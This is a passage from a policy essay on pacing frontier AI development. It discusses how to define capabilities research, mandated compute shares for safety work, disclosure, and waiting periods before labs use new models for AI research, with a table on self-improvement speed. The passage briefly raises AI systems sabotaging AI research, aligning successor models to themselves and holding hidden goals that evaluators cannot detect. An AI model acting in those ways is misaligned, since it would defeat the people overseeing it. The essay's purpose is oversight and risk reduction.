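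Most disputes would be about what counts as capabilities research. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) argues for a definition that still slows progress when companies rename or rearrange their work to escape it. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI, and they care little how the rule treats activities that use very little compute. They would not count everything a company does, though that would be safest, because they want companies to be able to use the remaining compute for safety research and because letting outsiders use the models spreads power and information.

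Enforcers can reasonably ignore small jobs, but a small experiment can produce a good idea. Magic reported matching the base version of a leading open model with about a fiftieth of the compute, and a company could test many such ideas on a modest number of chips. Methods whose benefits depend on scale, by contrast, need large experiments to show that they work, so a limit on research compute would hold them back.

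In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested a way to avoid the problem of definition. A company would have to spend perhaps 70% of its compute on serving customers and 25% on safety work, leaving only 5% for everything else. It would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions. Auditors wouldn't have to judge whether a project was really about safety, since few companies would want to publish a valuable improvement in capabilities. The government would adjust the two required shares according to a capability index, and could raise them if capabilities grew faster than intended.

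Companies could begin with disclosure, which most other limits also require. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how compute is allocated, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. Outside evaluators would monitor the figures.

### Waiting periods

A compute cap sets no minimum time between models, which matters more as AI systems take over building their successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes a speed limit against full recursive self-improvement among five principles for legislation. As Faisal describes it, a company that finished training a model that advanced the frontier would have to wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. This would give evaluators time to study the model before it influenced the next one. Lifland and colleagues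 had proposed a much longer delay, under which companies could use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

The length of the wait matters a great deal. Suppose each model helps build the next, and building takes 30 days once the company may use the previous model. The table assumes this and a cap of k = 2. The last column shows how far the model doing the research would lag behind the newest one on AECI if AECI rises 28.8 points a year, one of the faster estimates of Anthropic's recent progress.

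| Wait after training | Models in a year | Growth in compute over the year | Lag on AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 4,600-fold | 0 points |
| 14 days | 8.3 | 310-fold | 1 point |
| 60 days | 4.1 | 17-fold | 5 points |
| 90 days | 3.0 | 8-fold | 7 points |
| 9 months | 1.2 | 2-fold | 22 points |

No company could increase its compute 310-fold in a year, so chips would limit growth long before a cap with a two-week wait did. A wait of two or three months would make the cap a meaningful limit on growth over time. The effect is smaller if building a model takes 120 days instead of 30. In that case, a 90-day wait reduces the number of models a year from 3.0 to 1.7.

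These figures assume that the company starts on the next model only when the wait ends, but the rule doesn't require that. The company could begin the next training run immediately with help from older models. The wait would then keep the newest model out of the work without delaying the run. Anthropic voluntarily went a little further in late November 2026 when, according to Faisal, it delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement.

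A waiting period has the advantage of requiring no forecasts. It gives evaluators the same number of days after a small step as after a large one, even if the step came entirely from RL. Evaluators still have to decide which models advance the frontier, for which Kaplan's index would be useful, and check that employees aren't using a forbidden model. Lifland and colleagues think the longer delay also helps by postponing the point at which AI systems can sabotage AI research or align the next model to themselves.

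Whether a waiting period is long enough depends on what people can learn during it. Amodei believes that careful choices can make the risks very small, and rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei offers no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If evaluators have no test that can reveal a model's hidden goals, they will know little more about those goals after 90 days than after 14. A rule could instead end the wait when a specified result is achieved, as Pachocki's milestones do, with a minimum number of days so that nobody declares success too quickly.
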